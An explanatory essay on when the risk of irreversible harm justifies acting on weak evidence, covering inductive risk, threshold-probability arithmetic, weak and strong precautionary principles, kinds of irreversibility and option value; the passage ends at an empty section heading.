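# When irreversible harm justifies acting before the evidence is in, and when it does not

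## The question and the basic rule for acting under uncertainty

Irreversible harm is harm that nobody can undo, or that would be too expensive or slow to undo in practice. The extinction of a species is the usual example. With most other harms, a government can wait for good evidence, because it can stop an activity that turns out to do damage and repair what it can. When the damage is permanent, stopping the activity later won't reverse it. Since the 1970s, economists, lawyers and philosophers have argued over whether this justifies intervening on weaker evidence than usual, and how much weaker.

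People who favour early action say that proof tends to come too late. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Precautionary Principles* recounts that regulators disregarded the danger of asbestos because nobody had proved that it caused lung disease, and by the time scientists had done so, it was often too late to prevent severe damage. Casper, Krueger and Hadfield-Menell (2025), in *Pitfalls of Evidence-Based AI Policy*, add that calls for more evidence can be a tactic for delaying regulation, as they were for tobacco around 1965 and fossil fuels around 1985. Opponents of early action answer that this reasoning could justify banning anything, since almost any activity might do lasting damage and nobody can prove that it won't.

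The same dispute now extends to AI. Bills in the United States and Britain would ban superintelligent AI, meaning systems far more capable than people (Perrigo, 2026, *The Growing Push to Ban Superintelligent AI*). Miotti (2026), in *Governments Must Prohibit Superintelligent AI While We Still Can*, wants governments to act now instead of waiting for another warning shot. Reason's *Bernie Sanders’ ‘superintelligence’ ban would criminalize today’s AI* (2026) objects that the American bill penalizes current systems for what later ones might do, and that the sponsors themselves say AI already in use has the traits they want to ban.

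Both camps are partly right. Google DeepMind's *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (2025), a plan for making very general AI systems safe, describes an "evidence dilemma" in which waiting for conclusive evidence is not viable when the possible harm is severe, but measures based on thin evidence are more likely to backfire. Resolving the dilemma requires working out how much evidence is enough, which depends on how much harm a mistake would do.

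### Two ways of being wrong

The philosopher Richard Rudner made the classic argument for this in *The Scientist qua Scientist Makes Value Judgments* (1953). Evidence never completely verifies a hypothesis, so a scientist who accepts one has to decide that the evidence is strong enough. How strong it needs to be depends on how serious a mistake would be. We would want a high degree of confidence before accepting that a drug contains no lethal dose of a toxic ingredient, but much less before accepting that a batch of machine-stamped belt buckles has no defects. Rudner also wondered what probability the Manhattan Project scientists had required for the hypothesis that the first atomic explosion would not set off an uncontrollable chain reaction, and whether they had ever asked themselves the question in that form.

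One could object that scientists needn't accept any hypothesis, since they can report a probability and leave the decision to politicians. Rudner replied that reporting a probability of *p* already means accepting the hypothesis that the probability is *p*, which again requires judging that the evidence is good enough. This reply is rather hasty, and Steele, in *The scientist qua policy advisor makes value judgments*, grants that critics have rightly faulted his argument. She defends a narrower conclusion, that for practical reasons scientists who advise policymakers cannot avoid value judgements.

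Philosophers call the chance of wrongly accepting or rejecting a hypothesis *inductive risk*. Heather Douglas, in *Inductive Risk and Values in Science*, showed that it arises in research long before anyone announces a conclusion. Her main case is a 1978 study in which toxicologists at Dow Chemical dosed rats with dioxin, an industrial pollutant, for two years. Regulators relied heavily on the results. Pathologists have examined the same slides of rat liver at least three times, and their tumour counts differed. The first examination was for the original study, the second for the US Environmental Protection Agency in 1980 and the third for the paper industry in 1990. The seven experts in the 1990 review could not agree on how to classify the abnormalities, so they voted. Maine later relaxed its dioxin rules.

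If a pathologist treats every borderline growth as harmless, the study will produce *false negatives*, real harms that it misses, and the resulting rules will be too lax. Treating every borderline growth as cancer will produce *false positives*, and industry will pay for protection that nobody needed. With a given test, researchers can reduce one kind of error only by accepting more of the other. A bigger study reduces both, but Douglas cites a cost of roughly $3 million for a single two-year cancer study of 200 rats. With 50 animals in each dose group, such a study cannot detect an extra cancer in one animal out of a hundred.

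Some writers on risk assessment want to keep values out of the science and bring them in only at the decision stage. Hicks, Magnus and Wright (2019), in *Inductive Risk, Science, and Values*, defend the inductive-risk argument against them, arguing that research involves trade-offs that no formal method can settle. The dispute matters less to someone who must decide whether to intervene. Someone has to decide how much evidence is enough to act, and both sides agree that this choice should take into account the harm each of the two errors would cause.

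### The one-off threshold

Those costs also determine where the bar goes, at least in the simplest case. Suppose a government must decide once, now, whether to allow an activity, and expects to learn nothing more before it is too late to change course. Let *p* be the probability that the activity is harmful. Let G be the gain if it is harmless and L the net loss if it is harmful, with refusal counting as zero. The expected value of going ahead is then

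(1 − p) × G − p × L

Refusing is better when this is negative, which happens when p × L is larger than (1 − p) × G. Collecting the terms in *p* gives the rule: refuse if

p > G / (G + L)

The fraction on the right is the *threshold probability*, the probability of harm above which holding back is better than going ahead.

Suppose a project yields 10 in its first period. If it is harmless, it yields 30 more afterwards; if it is harmful, it causes a loss of 60. The decider does not discount the future and is risk-neutral, meaning only the average outcome matters. G is then 10 + 30 = 40 and L is 60 − 10 = 50, so the threshold is 40/90, or about 44%. At a 30% probability of harm, the project is worth 28 − 15 = 13 on average, so it should go ahead. At 60%, it is worth 16 − 30 = −14, so it should not go ahead.

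So even in this mild case the decider should sometimes refuse a project that is more likely than not to be harmless. Someone who insists on being 95% sure of the harm before refusing is behaving as though G were nineteen times L, when here it is smaller than L. (A scientist's 5% significance level is a different quantity. It limits how often a test will raise a false alarm when there is no effect, and does not give the probability that the harm is real.)

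Lawyers and doctors use the same arithmetic. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Legal Probabilism* sets out a version in which a court should convict only if the odds of guilt exceed the harm of convicting an innocent person divided by the harm of acquitting a guilty one. If the first mistake is nine times as bad, the probability of guilt must exceed 90%. If the two are equally bad, as they might be in a civil suit, it must exceed 50%. Refusing a harmless project corresponds to convicting an innocent person. A large L lowers the probability of harm needed to justify refusal, while a strong aversion to wrongful conviction raises the probability of guilt needed to convict.

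In medicine, the rule comes from Pauker and Kassirer's threshold model, which Djulbegovic, Hozo and colleagues (2018) re-examined in *The threshold model revisited*. A doctor should treat when the probability of disease exceeds 1/(1 + B/H), where B is the net benefit of treating a sick patient and H is the net harm of treating a healthy one. Replacing B with L and H with G gives G/(G + L) again.

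The medical version has two conditions that also apply here. First, no further diagnostic information is available, so the doctor must choose between treating and not treating on what they know now. Second, the probabilities and the values must be independent of each other. Djulbegovic and colleagues warn of double counting when the same bad outcome enters both. A regulator can make a similar mistake by raising *p* because the harm would be severe, then counting that severity again in L. Some philosophers recommend giving extra weight to evidence of danger, but critics cited in the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy reply that this distorts people's beliefs about the world in the long run. The threshold already reflects how bad the harm would be, so the regulator can estimate *p* from the evidence alone.

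The arithmetic is also the same wherever *p* comes from. It can come from direct observation that the harm occurs, but *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (2025), on the most advanced AI systems, also counts modelling, simulation, adversarial testing and historical experience as evidence. These may support only a rough estimate, but that is sometimes enough. If credible estimates for the project run from 10% to 30%, the decider can go ahead without settling which is right, because all of them are below the 44% threshold. If they run from 50% to 80%, the decider should refuse. The estimates leave the decision open only if their range includes 44%.

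### Severity, uncertainty and irreversibility

If the harm is ten times worse, a loss of 600 instead of 60, L rises to 590 and the threshold falls to 40/630, a little over 6%. With a loss of 6,000, it falls below 1%. Severity alone lowers the threshold here. The calculation would be the same if people could repair all the damage at enormous expense.

People who argue from irreversibility are often relying on severity without noticing. Permanent harms tend to be worse than temporary ones because the damage continues, and that is a good reason to enter a larger number for L. But this just applies the ordinary rule, with no special allowance for permanence. Sunstein (2008), in *Two Conceptions of Irreversible Environmental Harm*, describes irreversibility in this role as a kind of amplifier, and points out that it amplifies very little when the harm is small. For example, losing a wisdom tooth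 is irreversible, but people don't propose special precautions against it.

Uncertainty is also distinct from irreversibility. Demolishing a medieval church is irreversible, but the result may be certain, and then the owner and the planners are arguing about values, not evidence. Decision theorists distinguish degrees of not knowing. Under *risk*, the possible outcomes and their probabilities are known; under *uncertainty*, the outcomes are known but the probabilities are missing or imprecise; under *ignorance*, even the list of outcomes is incomplete. The threshold rule fits risk best. It also works under uncertainty if the whole range of estimates falls on one side of the threshold, but it is of little help under ignorance.

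The best reason to give irreversibility extra weight, when L already includes everything bad about the harm, is that a decider who takes an irreversible step can no longer use what they learn afterwards. Economists call the value of that lost flexibility *option value*. The one-off rule leaves it out because it assumes that nothing more will be learned. Sunstein sums up the attitude of those who stress irreversibility as "act, then learn", as opposed to the more familiar "wait and learn". In *Irreversible and Catastrophic* (2006), he therefore proposed separate principles for regulators who lack information, who should pay something to keep the ability to prevent irreversible harm later and take special precautions against the worst case when the harm could be catastrophic.

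### The precautionary principle, weak and strong

International law tends not to distinguish these properties. The best-known text is Principle 15 of the United Nations' *Rio Declaration on Environment and Development* (1992), which states that where there are threats of serious or irreversible damage, "lack of full scientific certainty ..." to postpone cost-effective measures to protect the environment. It is the usual reference point for the *precautionary principle*, a family of rules that reject scientific uncertainty as a reason to delay protection against such damage.

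Because of that "or", the wording would cover a harm that is irreversible but trivial. More importantly, the sentence rules out only one excuse for delay. A minister may still refuse to act because the measure costs too much or wouldn't work, or because the harm is too unlikely.

If the project above has a 20% probability of harm, a government can approve it and comply with Principle 15, because its reason is that the project is worth 32 − 10 = 22 on average. If the probability is 60%, an official who approves it because "the harm isn't proven" is giving the reason that Rio excludes. Rio sets no threshold, so the official would have to get the 44% threshold from somewhere else. Courts have since had to decide what the principle requires in practice.

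For that reason philosophers and lawyers class Rio as a *weak* version of the principle. The standard example of a *strong* version is the statement in *Wingspread Conference on the Precautionary Principle* (1998), from the Science and Environmental Health Network (SEHN). SEHN had brought together 32 scientists, lawyers, treaty negotiators and activists from the United States, Canada and Europe, who complained that risk assessment and cost-benefit analysis give new products the benefit of the doubt. Under their version, when an activity raises threats of harm to health or the environment, "precautionary measures should be taken" even if science has not fully established cause and effect, and the proponent of the activity bears the burden of proof. The threat need not be serious or irreversible, and the statement does not mention cost-effectiveness.

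In *The Paralyzing Principle*, Sunstein (2002) called the weak versions unobjectionable but attacked the strong one because, applied consistently, it forbids every course of action, including doing nothing. His example was arsenic in American drinking water. In the worst case, keeping the old limit might have caused over 100 deaths a year. The stricter limit would cost more than $200 million a year and might save as few as six lives. But spending on that scale makes people poorer, and on some estimates, which Sunstein reported without endorsing, the lost income could cause as many as 30 deaths. The stricter limit therefore also carries a threat of harm, so under the strong version its proponents would have to prove it safe.

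The strong principle comes close to setting G at zero, as if refusing gave up nothing. The threshold G/(G + L) is then zero, and any probability of harm is enough to refuse. That would be reasonable for an activity nobody would miss, but the arsenic case shows how easily people overlook what refusing gives up. The Wingspread participants did ask decision-makers to examine the full range of alternatives, including no action. Doing that properly means putting a value on what each alternative gives up, which requires an estimate of G. The burden of proof then settles only who has to produce the evidence and who loses if there isn't any.

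## Deciding whether a harm is irreversible

Every loss is irreversible in one sense, because time runs one way, so the term needs a narrower meaning before it can be used to justify anything. Sunstein gives the example of a man who plays tennis this afternoon instead of working and can never get the afternoon back. If a government delays an Alaskan oil project by five years, nobody will have that oil during those years. Any act, including waiting, is irreversible if described narrowly enough. When someone claims that a project would do irreversible harm, decision-makers should therefore ask which loss the person means and why nobody could make up for it.

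Scientists often don't define what they mean by "irreversible". In *The concepts of irreversibility and reversibility in research on anthropogenic environmental changes*, Buhr, Lenzi and colleagues (2025) found that about three quarters of the 91 articles in which one of these concepts played a substantial part did not define it. Of another 319 articles that used the words only in passing, more than a third included a warning. The warnings may be well founded, but a reader can't tell from them whether anyone has investigated if the damage can be repaired.

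Whether a harm counts as irreversible can depend on the definition. Buhr and colleagues quote two from the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change. In its fifth assessment, a change is irreversible if natural recovery takes much longer than the change itself took. In its sixth, a change is irreversible if natural recovery takes much longer than "the time scale of interest". Suppose a lake deteriorates in two years and recovers in twenty. The damage is irreversible by the older test, taken on its own. By the newer one, someone planning for the next century can call it reversible, but someone who fishes there for a living probably can't. Both tests count only natural recovery, so a government can't use either to judge whether it could repair the lake itself.

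### Lost flexibility and irreplaceable loss

Sunstein thinks that people who worry about irreversible harm have one of two things in mind. The first is lost flexibility, which economists price as option value. In an example he takes from the economists Kenneth Arrow and Anthony Fisher, the authorities must decide whether to open a redwood forest to clear-cutting before they know the costs and benefits. They should be willing to pay up to the option value to keep the forest standing for now, for instance by giving up a few years of timber revenue.

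Someone who argues this way has to show more than that the harm is permanent. Fisher lists three conditions: future costs and benefits are uncertain, time is likely to reduce the uncertainty, and at least one of the options is irreversible. The evidence of harm can be fairly weak, because the point of waiting is to get better evidence.

The other conception comes from environmental ethics. People who object to the loss of a tiger species mean that it was unique and that nothing, including money, can replace it. Philosophers call such goods *incommensurable*, meaning that people don't value them on the same scale as money or as each other. For example, an artificial watercourse may not replace a wild river that people valued for its origins and history. Sunstein stresses that this doesn't make such goods infinitely valuable, since people routinely limit what they will pay to see a friend or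 protect a beach.

Uniqueness doesn't affect how likely a harm is, so it lowers the evidence needed only if it makes the loss larger. But it does affect how a decider should estimate the loss, L. If a mine would destroy a village's burial ground, the company can't set L at the amount it offers in compensation, because the villagers may accept no substitute. The estimate should rest on what they value about the place, which outsiders may find hard to judge. Sunstein (2018) acknowledges in *Irreparability as Irreversibility* that outsiders may never know whether an attempt at repair was enough.

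This conception is also a poor way to settle a dispute, because both sides can appeal to it. Defense Distributed, an American nonprofit, wanted to publish computer files for making guns at home, and the State Department wanted to stop it. The organisation said it would lose its freedom of speech, and American courts treat even a brief loss of that freedom as irreparable. The government said that national security would suffer. Money can't replace either loss, so calling them irreplaceable doesn't help to choose between them. In *Defense Distributed v. United States Department of State* (2016), Judge Davis, writing for the majority of an appeals court, compared how long each loss would last. He found that the harm to security might be permanent and the harm to speech temporary, and ruled for the government at that stage.

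### Degrees of irreversibility

Sunstein suggests asking, for most harms, what it would cost to reverse them. Verbruggen (2013), in *Revocability and reversibility in societal decision-making*, describes a scale that runs from flexibility through rigidity to preclusion, with irreversibility as the absolute end. An action's position on the scale depends on how long its effects last, how much it costs to revoke, and whether something else could substitute for what is lost. Substitution depends on whether people value the thing itself or what it does. Someone whose warehouse burns down will be content with another, but a good copy won't satisfy the owner of a burnt Vermeer.

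The difficulty of reversing a change doesn't always rise smoothly. Ecologists use the term *hysteresis* when removing the cause of a change isn't enough to undo it and a larger push in the opposite direction is needed. Buhr and colleagues cite research that tries to distinguish hysteresis from truly irreversible change in grassland that has turned into juniper woodland. A land manager who overlooks hysteresis will assume that reducing the cause later is enough to reverse the change.

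To place a harm on the scale, a decider should ask:

- What exactly would have to be restored: the original thing, or only its function?
- Who would restore it, and would they be able and willing to?
- What would it cost, compared with what those people can afford?
- How long would it take, and what else would be lost in the meantime?
- Would the means of repair survive the harm?

People tend to forget the last of these. In *Irreversibility*, Sunstein (2010) applies his two conceptions to problems including the overuse of antibiotics. Overuse helps resistant bacteria spread, and the drugs doctors would have used against them stop working.

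### An extinct wolf, a lasting pollutant and a copied file

Extinction used to be a clear case of irreversible harm, but in April 2025 Colossal Biosciences, an American company, announced that it had re-created the dire wolf, which died out about 12,000 years ago. It has since added two pups, for a total of five animals, according to National Geographic's *What a New Litter of ‘Dire Wolves’ Reveals About the Future* (2026). The company edits the DNA of grey wolves to produce larger animals with thick white fur. The IUCN SSC Canid Specialist Group, the main international body of experts on wild dogs and wolves, argues in *Conservation perspectives on gene editing in wild canids* (2025) that these animals are neither dire wolves nor adequate proxies for them. It objects that grey wolves and dire wolves differ by thousands of genes, of which the company edited only a handful, and that the mammoths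 and giant ground sloths that dire wolves hunted are also extinct.

Whether an extinction can be reversed depends on what one wants back. Nield (2026), in *Here's Why The Dire Wolf Really Wasn't Brought Back From Extinction*, reports an argument by the biologist Andrew Davinack and the biochemist Charlotte Daniels that a species is a continuous line of descent, which extinction ends. Gene editing can reproduce some of a species' traits, or perhaps supply an animal that fills a similar place in nature, but these are different goals from restoring the species. Even a breeding population is some way off. The five animals carry DNA from only two grey wolves, when the company would ideally like 50, and because both were male, the pack has no fertile females. Davinack and Daniels think that preserved cells or embryos offer a better route. This is possible only if somebody stored them in time. Scientists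 tried it with the Pyrenean ibex in 2003, but the animal did not survive.

Cost is the main obstacle to removing PFAS, a large group of very persistent industrial chemicals, from the environment. Miller, Rensmo and colleagues (2026), in *Allowing Unlimited PFAS Manufacturing Contradicts the Core Intention*, describe removal as technically and economically difficult, "if not impossible". *Fluoropolymers across Their Life Cycle* (2026) puts the typical cost of treating soil and water at €1 million to €10 million per kilogram. It estimates that the European Union produces 40,000 to 95,000 tonnes a year of fluoropolymers, the plastics in this group. If factories released only 0.003% of that, 1.2 to 2.9 tonnes would escape each year. Removing a year's releases at those prices would cost €1.2 billion to €29 billion.

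A rich country could pay for some of this. *Global Disparities in the Regulation of PFASs* (2026) cites a European Commission assessment that fully meeting the EU's environmental standards for PFAS would cost up to €1.7 trillion by 2050, and argues that developing countries, and many developed ones, could not afford the costs of this pollution. The same contamination is therefore more reversible in some places than in others. Unlike extinction, the contamination gets worse with every release, so stopping late is still much better than not stopping.

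Deleting a published file is easy but does almost nothing to undo the harm, because other people may have copies. Defense Distributed began posting its files in 2012, including those for a plastic pistol, and took them down after the State Department wrote to it in May 2013. By then people had downloaded the pistol files hundreds of thousands of times, and other websites still offered them in 2016. Davis reasoned that a temporary order allowing publication would in effect be permanent, because files posted in the meantime "would never go away". The government would need control over the copies to repair the damage, and it loses that control once the files are published.

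Judge Jones, dissenting, pointed out that many of the files were already widely available and that the organisation had been unable to publish for over three years. Davis replied that it also planned to release new files. Both points are sound, but they apply to different files. Suppressing a file that has already spread prevents little further harm, so the argument from irreversibility is strongest for unreleased files. A permanent disclosure also does not always do permanent harm. A leaked list of passwords may stay online forever, but it is useless once everyone on it has changed their password.

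### Physical, economic and political irreversibility

A harm is *physically* irreversible if no known process can undo it, as when a lineage dies out. It is *economically* irreversible if people could undo it, but only at a cost they can't or won't bear. It is *politically* irreversible if the people who could reverse it lose the power or the wish to do so.

Only physical irreversibility is mainly a matter for natural scientists. In *The Concept of Irreversibility*, Manson (2007) separates the thermodynamic, medical and economic senses of "irreversible" and asks whether each is purely descriptive or partly a value judgement. Calling a harm "too expensive to reverse" is clearly partly a value judgement, since it depends on how much people want back what was lost. Officials can also use that claim as an excuse for not trying.

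A political decision can become irreversible even when undoing it would cost little. A government that cancels elections could hold them next month at little expense, but the voters who would have removed it have lost their usual means of doing so. How often democracies recover from this is an empirical question. People can also lose the wish to reverse a decision. In a 1989 ruling that Sunstein discusses, Judge Stephen Breyer suggested that decision-makers may have a deep-rooted instinct not to tear down projects once they are built. They may therefore finish a half-built road through wild land even if a later study finds that it was a mistake.

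A road may be politically irreversible even if an engineer says it can be dismantled. The decision-maker also needs to know who will control the decision in ten years and what they would gain by keeping the road. Political irreversibility isn't always bad. Sunstein observes that a constitution deliberately gives up some flexibility so that firm rules will bind later governments.

### Common mistakes

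Sometimes only part of a disaster is irreversible. If a flood wrecks a town and kills ten people, the town can rebuild its houses, however expensive that is, but the deaths are permanent. A decider should consider the two separately, because the case for protecting the houses depends on how the cost of prevention compares with the cost of rebuilding. Calling the whole disaster irreversible can also discourage useful repairs. Buhr and colleagues warn against treating irreversible change to the global environment as a reason to give up on local restoration, which can often achieve a partial recovery.

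A harm that heals slowly should be judged by how many years it lasts, but people mistakenly treat it either as permanent or as no great problem. Suppose a project gains 40 if it is harmless and, if it is harmful, causes a net loss of 2 a year until the damage heals. Ignoring discounting and the cost of repair, L is 10 if healing takes 5 years, 80 if it takes 40 years and 400 if it takes 200 years. The threshold probability, G/(G + L), is then 80%, 33% or 9%. The slowest-healing harm therefore justifies refusal on far weaker evidence than the quickest, even though none of the three is permanent.

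A slow recovery may still involve permanent losses. Glaciers can return on geological timescales, but species that die out in the meantime will not come back. How far ahead to look is partly an ethical choice. Buhr and colleagues note that two influential studies of climate tipping points distinguish a "political time horizon" of less than a century from an "ethical" one of 1,000 or 10,000 years.

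People overlook that refusing or delaying an activity can also cause irreversible losses. A five-year delay in drilling for the Alaskan oil may forfeit only part of its value, because the oil stays in the ground, but a patient who dies while a regulator studies a new drug loses any benefit the drug could have offered. Precautions can also require spending that nobody can recover. Sunstein points out that cutting greenhouse gas emissions requires such investments and may increase reliance on nuclear power, which has its own irreversible risks. He still concluded that the permanent losses from climate change were large enough to justify greater investment in cutting emissions.

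## Calculating how much irreversibility lowers the evidence needed

The one-off threshold of 44% assumes that the decider will learn nothing more until it is too late, but people often could learn more. A toxicology study may finish next year, or botanists may survey a valley before anyone decides whether to flood it. The decider can then wait for the results before choosing, instead of going ahead or refusing for good. Economists have worked out how much the chance to wait should count.

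Two papers began this work. *Environmental Preservation, Uncertainty, and Irreversibility* (Arrow and Fisher, 1974) dealt with the development of natural areas. *Investment decisions under uncertainty* (Henry, 1974) dealt with a ring road around Paris that threatened public forests. Both found that planners who ignore the prospect of better information will be too ready to develop now.

### The two-period model

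In the simplified version that Fisher and Hanemann (1989), in *Option Value*, set out, a planner is responsible for a tract of wild land and knows what developing it would yield in the first period. Nobody yet knows how valuable the land will be later if it stays wild. A plant that grows there might turn out to have medical uses, for example. The decision runs as follows:

1. In the first period, the planner either develops the land or leaves it wild.
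2. Before the second period, the planner learns what the wild land is worth.
3. In the second period, a planner who left the land wild chooses again, using the new information. A planner who developed it has no choice left.

The planner finds the best first step by working backwards. For each thing they might learn, they find the best second-period choice. They then average the values of those choices, weighted by probability, and compare that average with the value of developing now.

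The model assumes that the information arrives whatever the planner does in the first period. Fisher and Hanemann think this assumption fits many conservation decisions, because people can find out what a plant is good for by studying it, without clearing its habitat.

In the model, "waiting" means that the planner leaves the land alone. A government that lets an activity continue while it commissions more studies may say it is waiting for evidence, but in the model it has already gone ahead. *Information and the Dynamics of Environmental Protection* (Fisher and Hanemann, 1986) gives the example of a polluted lake. If the authorities control the pollution and later learn that the lake was never in danger, they can let the pollution resume. If they do nothing and the lake changes irreversibly, controlling the pollution later won't undo the change.

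### How the threshold falls from 44% to 17%

The project from the one-off case yields 10 in its first period, followed in the second by a gain of 30 if it is harmless or a loss of 60 if it is harmful. Going ahead now is therefore worth

10 + 30 × (1 − p) − 60 × p = 40 − 90p

Now suppose that the truth will come out after one period whether or not the project has started. A decider who waits gives up the first 10. They then start the project only if it is harmless, so waiting is worth

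30 × (1 − p)

Waiting is better when 30 − 30p is larger than 40 − 90p, which happens when p is above a threshold of one sixth, or about 17%.

At a 30% probability of harm, going ahead now is worth 13 on average, which would justify the project if the choice were now or never. But waiting is worth 21, so a decision-maker who can wait should do so, even though the project is probably harmless.

If the project were reversible, so that the owner could dismantle it for free as soon as it proved harmful, nobody would suffer the loss of 60. Going ahead would be worth 10 + 30 × (1 − p), which is always 10 more than waiting, so the decider should start at once however likely the harm is.

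Most real cases lie somewhere in between. If dismantling the project costs 20, waiting is justified only when the probability of harm is above 10/20, or 50%. If it costs 40, the threshold is 25%. Once it costs 60 or more, dismantling is no better for the owner than bearing the harm, so the threshold stays at 17%.

The lower threshold changes how a decider should treat disputed estimates. In the one-off case, a decider with estimates running from 10% to 30% could go ahead without settling which was right. That is no longer possible, because the new threshold of 17% falls within that range. If the estimates run from 20% to 40%, the decider should now postpone a project that would have been approved in the one-off case.

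Waiting is also better than refusing permanently. At a 60% probability of harm, the one-off rule leads to refusal, which is worth 0. A decider who waits has a 40% chance of finding that the project is harmless and gaining 30, so waiting is worth 12. The prospect of learning is therefore a reason to postpone the project rather than start it immediately or ban it permanently.

### Why averages mislead

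Cost-benefit analysts often replace an uncertain payoff with its average. This undervalues waiting when a later choice will depend on what people learn.

In the 30% case, waiting is worth 0.7 × 30 + 0.3 × 0 = 21, because a decider who had waited and learned the truth would refuse a harmful project and get nothing. Starting now is worth 13. An analyst working with averages would value the project, if it started in the second period, at 0.7 × 30 − 0.3 × 60 = 3, and wrongly conclude that waiting is pointless. The 3 includes a 30% chance of losing 60, which the decider would never accept after learning that the project was harmful.

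An informed decider, who picks the best course of action for each case separately, always does at least as well as the analyst, who has picked one for the average case. This is an instance of Jensen's inequality, which Fisher and Hanemann use in their proof. Going ahead now is worth 13 with or without new information, because an irreversible step leaves no later choice to improve. Averaging therefore undervalues waiting but values going ahead correctly, which biases the choice towards the irreversible step.

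Fisher and Hanemann (1985), in *Quasi-Option Value*, describe the remedy as a "shadow tax" on development. An analyst who keeps using averages can still reach the right decision by taxing the project for the value of the information that going ahead makes useless. In the example the tax is 21 − 3 = 18, which reduces the value of going ahead from 13 to −5, below the 3 that the analyst assigned to postponement.

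The decider in the example cares only about the average outcome, so this result doesn't depend on disliking risk. Irreversible steps can still be right. At a 10% probability of harm, going ahead is worth 31 and waiting is worth 27, so the project should start now. Arrow and Fisher likewise argued in 1974 that irreversibility reduces a project's benefits, which the planner should then weigh against the costs as usual.

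Their proof and Henry's apply when choices are all-or-nothing or when benefits rise in proportion to the scale of development. Economists have since argued over how widely the result holds beyond those cases. Narain, Hanemann and Fisher (2002), in *Uncertainty, Learning, and the Irreversibility Effect*, think the mathematical exceptions are probably unimportant in practice, though the result can also fail for a more ordinary reason, when waiting yields no new information or itself does permanent damage.

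### The bad news principle

The 17% threshold is the cost of delay divided by the avoidable loss, 10/60. The later gain of 30 isn't in it.

Bernanke (1980) reached the same rule in *Irreversibility, Uncertainty, and Cyclical Investment*, while studying why business investment rises and falls so sharply. A firm should make an irreversible investment only if the cost of delay is greater than the probability that the investment is a mistake multiplied by the size of the mistake. For the project above, that means going ahead only if 10 is greater than 60p. In the published article of 1983, he called the underlying idea the "bad news principle", meaning that the decision to invest now depends on how bad the possible bad news is and is unaffected by how good the possible good news is.

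Maoz (2004), in *More on Bernanke's "Bad News Principle"*, explains why the good outcome cancels out when a firm compares investing now with waiting. If the news is good, a firm that waited will invest then and collect the same subsequent profits as if it had invested at the start. Those profits make the project more attractive, but they can't be a reason to prefer either course. Maoz adds that a regulation that reduces only very high profits makes an investment less valuable but can leave its timing unchanged.

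The principle can favor delaying a very valuable project and immediately starting one that is barely worthwhile. Suppose the later gain from the project is 300 instead of 30. At a 30% probability of harm, going ahead is worth 10 + 210 − 18 = 202, but waiting is worth 210, so the decider should wait. A project that yields 10 at once and nothing later, with a 15% chance of the same loss of 60, is worth only 10 − 9 = 1 on average, but it should start immediately because waiting would leave nothing to gain. Supporters of a project often stress how much it could yield if all goes well. A large potential yield is a good reason to want the project eventually, but it is a reason to start today only to the extent that delay would reduce the yield.

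Let *c* be the cost of delay, *g* the later gain and D the avoidable loss, with *c* smaller than D. The two thresholds are then

now or never: (c + g) / (D + g)

with learning: c / D

With *c* at 10, *g* at 30 and *D* at 60, these come to 44% and 17%. If *g* is 300, the first rises to 86%, and if *g* is only 3, it falls to 21%. The second stays at 17% in both cases. The prospect of learning therefore makes the most difference to projects whose benefits lie mainly in the future, and very little to projects whose benefits come quickly.

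The formulas also limit how much irreversibility can lower the evidence needed. However large D is, the now-or-never threshold is at most (c + g)/c times the threshold with learning. In the example that ratio is 40/10, so the prospect of learning can lower the probability needed to justify holding off by a factor of four at most. If the loss is 600, it lowers the threshold from a little over 6% to just under 2%. Most of the drop from 44% comes from the severity of the harm, which the one-off rule already takes into account. Someone who wants to hold back at a probability of one in ten thousand has to show that the loss is enormous or that waiting sacrifices almost nothing, because permanence alone doesn't lower the threshold that far.

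### Two measures of the value of waiting

Economists calculate the value of being able to wait in two ways. For the same project, at a 30% probability of harm, one method gives 18 and the other gives 8.

*Quasi-option value* is the value of what the decider will learn if they don't take the irreversible step now. It equals the value of waiting and learning (21) minus the value of postponing the project without getting new information (3), which is 18, the same as the shadow tax. The *Dixit-Pindyck option value*, named after the economists Avinash Dixit and Robert Pindyck, is how much the chance to wait and learn improves on the best now-or-never choice. Here that choice is to go ahead, which is worth 13, so the option value is 21 − 13 = 8.

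Traeger (2014), in *On option values in environmental and resource economics*, explains that quasi-option value measures what learning is worth given that the decider holds off, while the Dixit-Pindyck value measures the net gain from holding off given that the decider will learn. The difference matters when information costs money. Suppose that the truth will come out only if someone pays for a study that takes one period. A decider who is free to start the project today should pay no more than 8 for the study, because they could go ahead without it and get 13. If a court has already blocked the project for the first period, the decider should pay up to 18, because without the study they can expect only 3. (A study that gave the answer immediately would be worth 15 to the decider who is free to start, since they could begin a harmless project without losing the first 10.)

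The figures for other probabilities are:

| Probability of harm | Go ahead now | Wait blindly | Wait and learn | Quasi-option value | Dixit-Pindyck option value |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 31 | 21 | 27 | 6 | 0 |
| 20% | 22 | 12 | 24 | 12 | 2 |
| 30% | 13 | 3 | 21 | 18 | 8 |
| 60% | −14 | 0 | 12 | 12 | 12 |

The Dixit-Pindyck value is easier to use. If it is positive, the decision-maker should wait. If it is zero, they should go ahead as long as the project's expected value is positive.

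Quasi-option value needs more care, because it can be positive even when the decider should go ahead, as it is at 10%. It can also be smaller than the project's average value when the decider should wait. At 20%, it is 12 and the project's average value is 22. An earlier version of Traeger's article, *What's the Option?* (2013), deals with this by adding what he calls the *simple option value*, the value of being able to start the project later even if the decider learns nothing. At 20% this is also 12, so the total is 24, which is more than 22, and the decider should wait.

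Specialists have also confused quasi-option value, which is never negative, with the net benefit of preservation, which can be. Fisher and Hanemann wrote their 1985 note partly to correct the economist A. M. Freeman on this point. At 10%, for example, the quasi-option value is 6, but waiting is 4 worse than going ahead. Fisher and Hanemann agreed with Freeman that quasi-option value is a result of a properly structured analysis, not an input to it. An analyst who has already compared going ahead with waiting and learning would count the value of the information twice by adding quasi-option value.

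Quasi-option value also differs from the ordinary value of information, which is how much better off a decider would be with the information than without it, making the best choice in each case. Hanemann (1989), in *Information and the concept of option value*, showed that the two are distinct but that one sets a bound on the other. As he and Fisher wrote that year, quasi-option value is a *conditional* value of information, because it assumes that the decider has held off. It is never smaller than the ordinary value. At a 10% probability of harm, the ordinary value is zero, because the decider should start the project without waiting for the information. At 30% it is 8. A research agency that used quasi-option value as the worth of its study would claim 6 at the lower probability and 18 at the higher.

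### Why firms should demand more than a positive return

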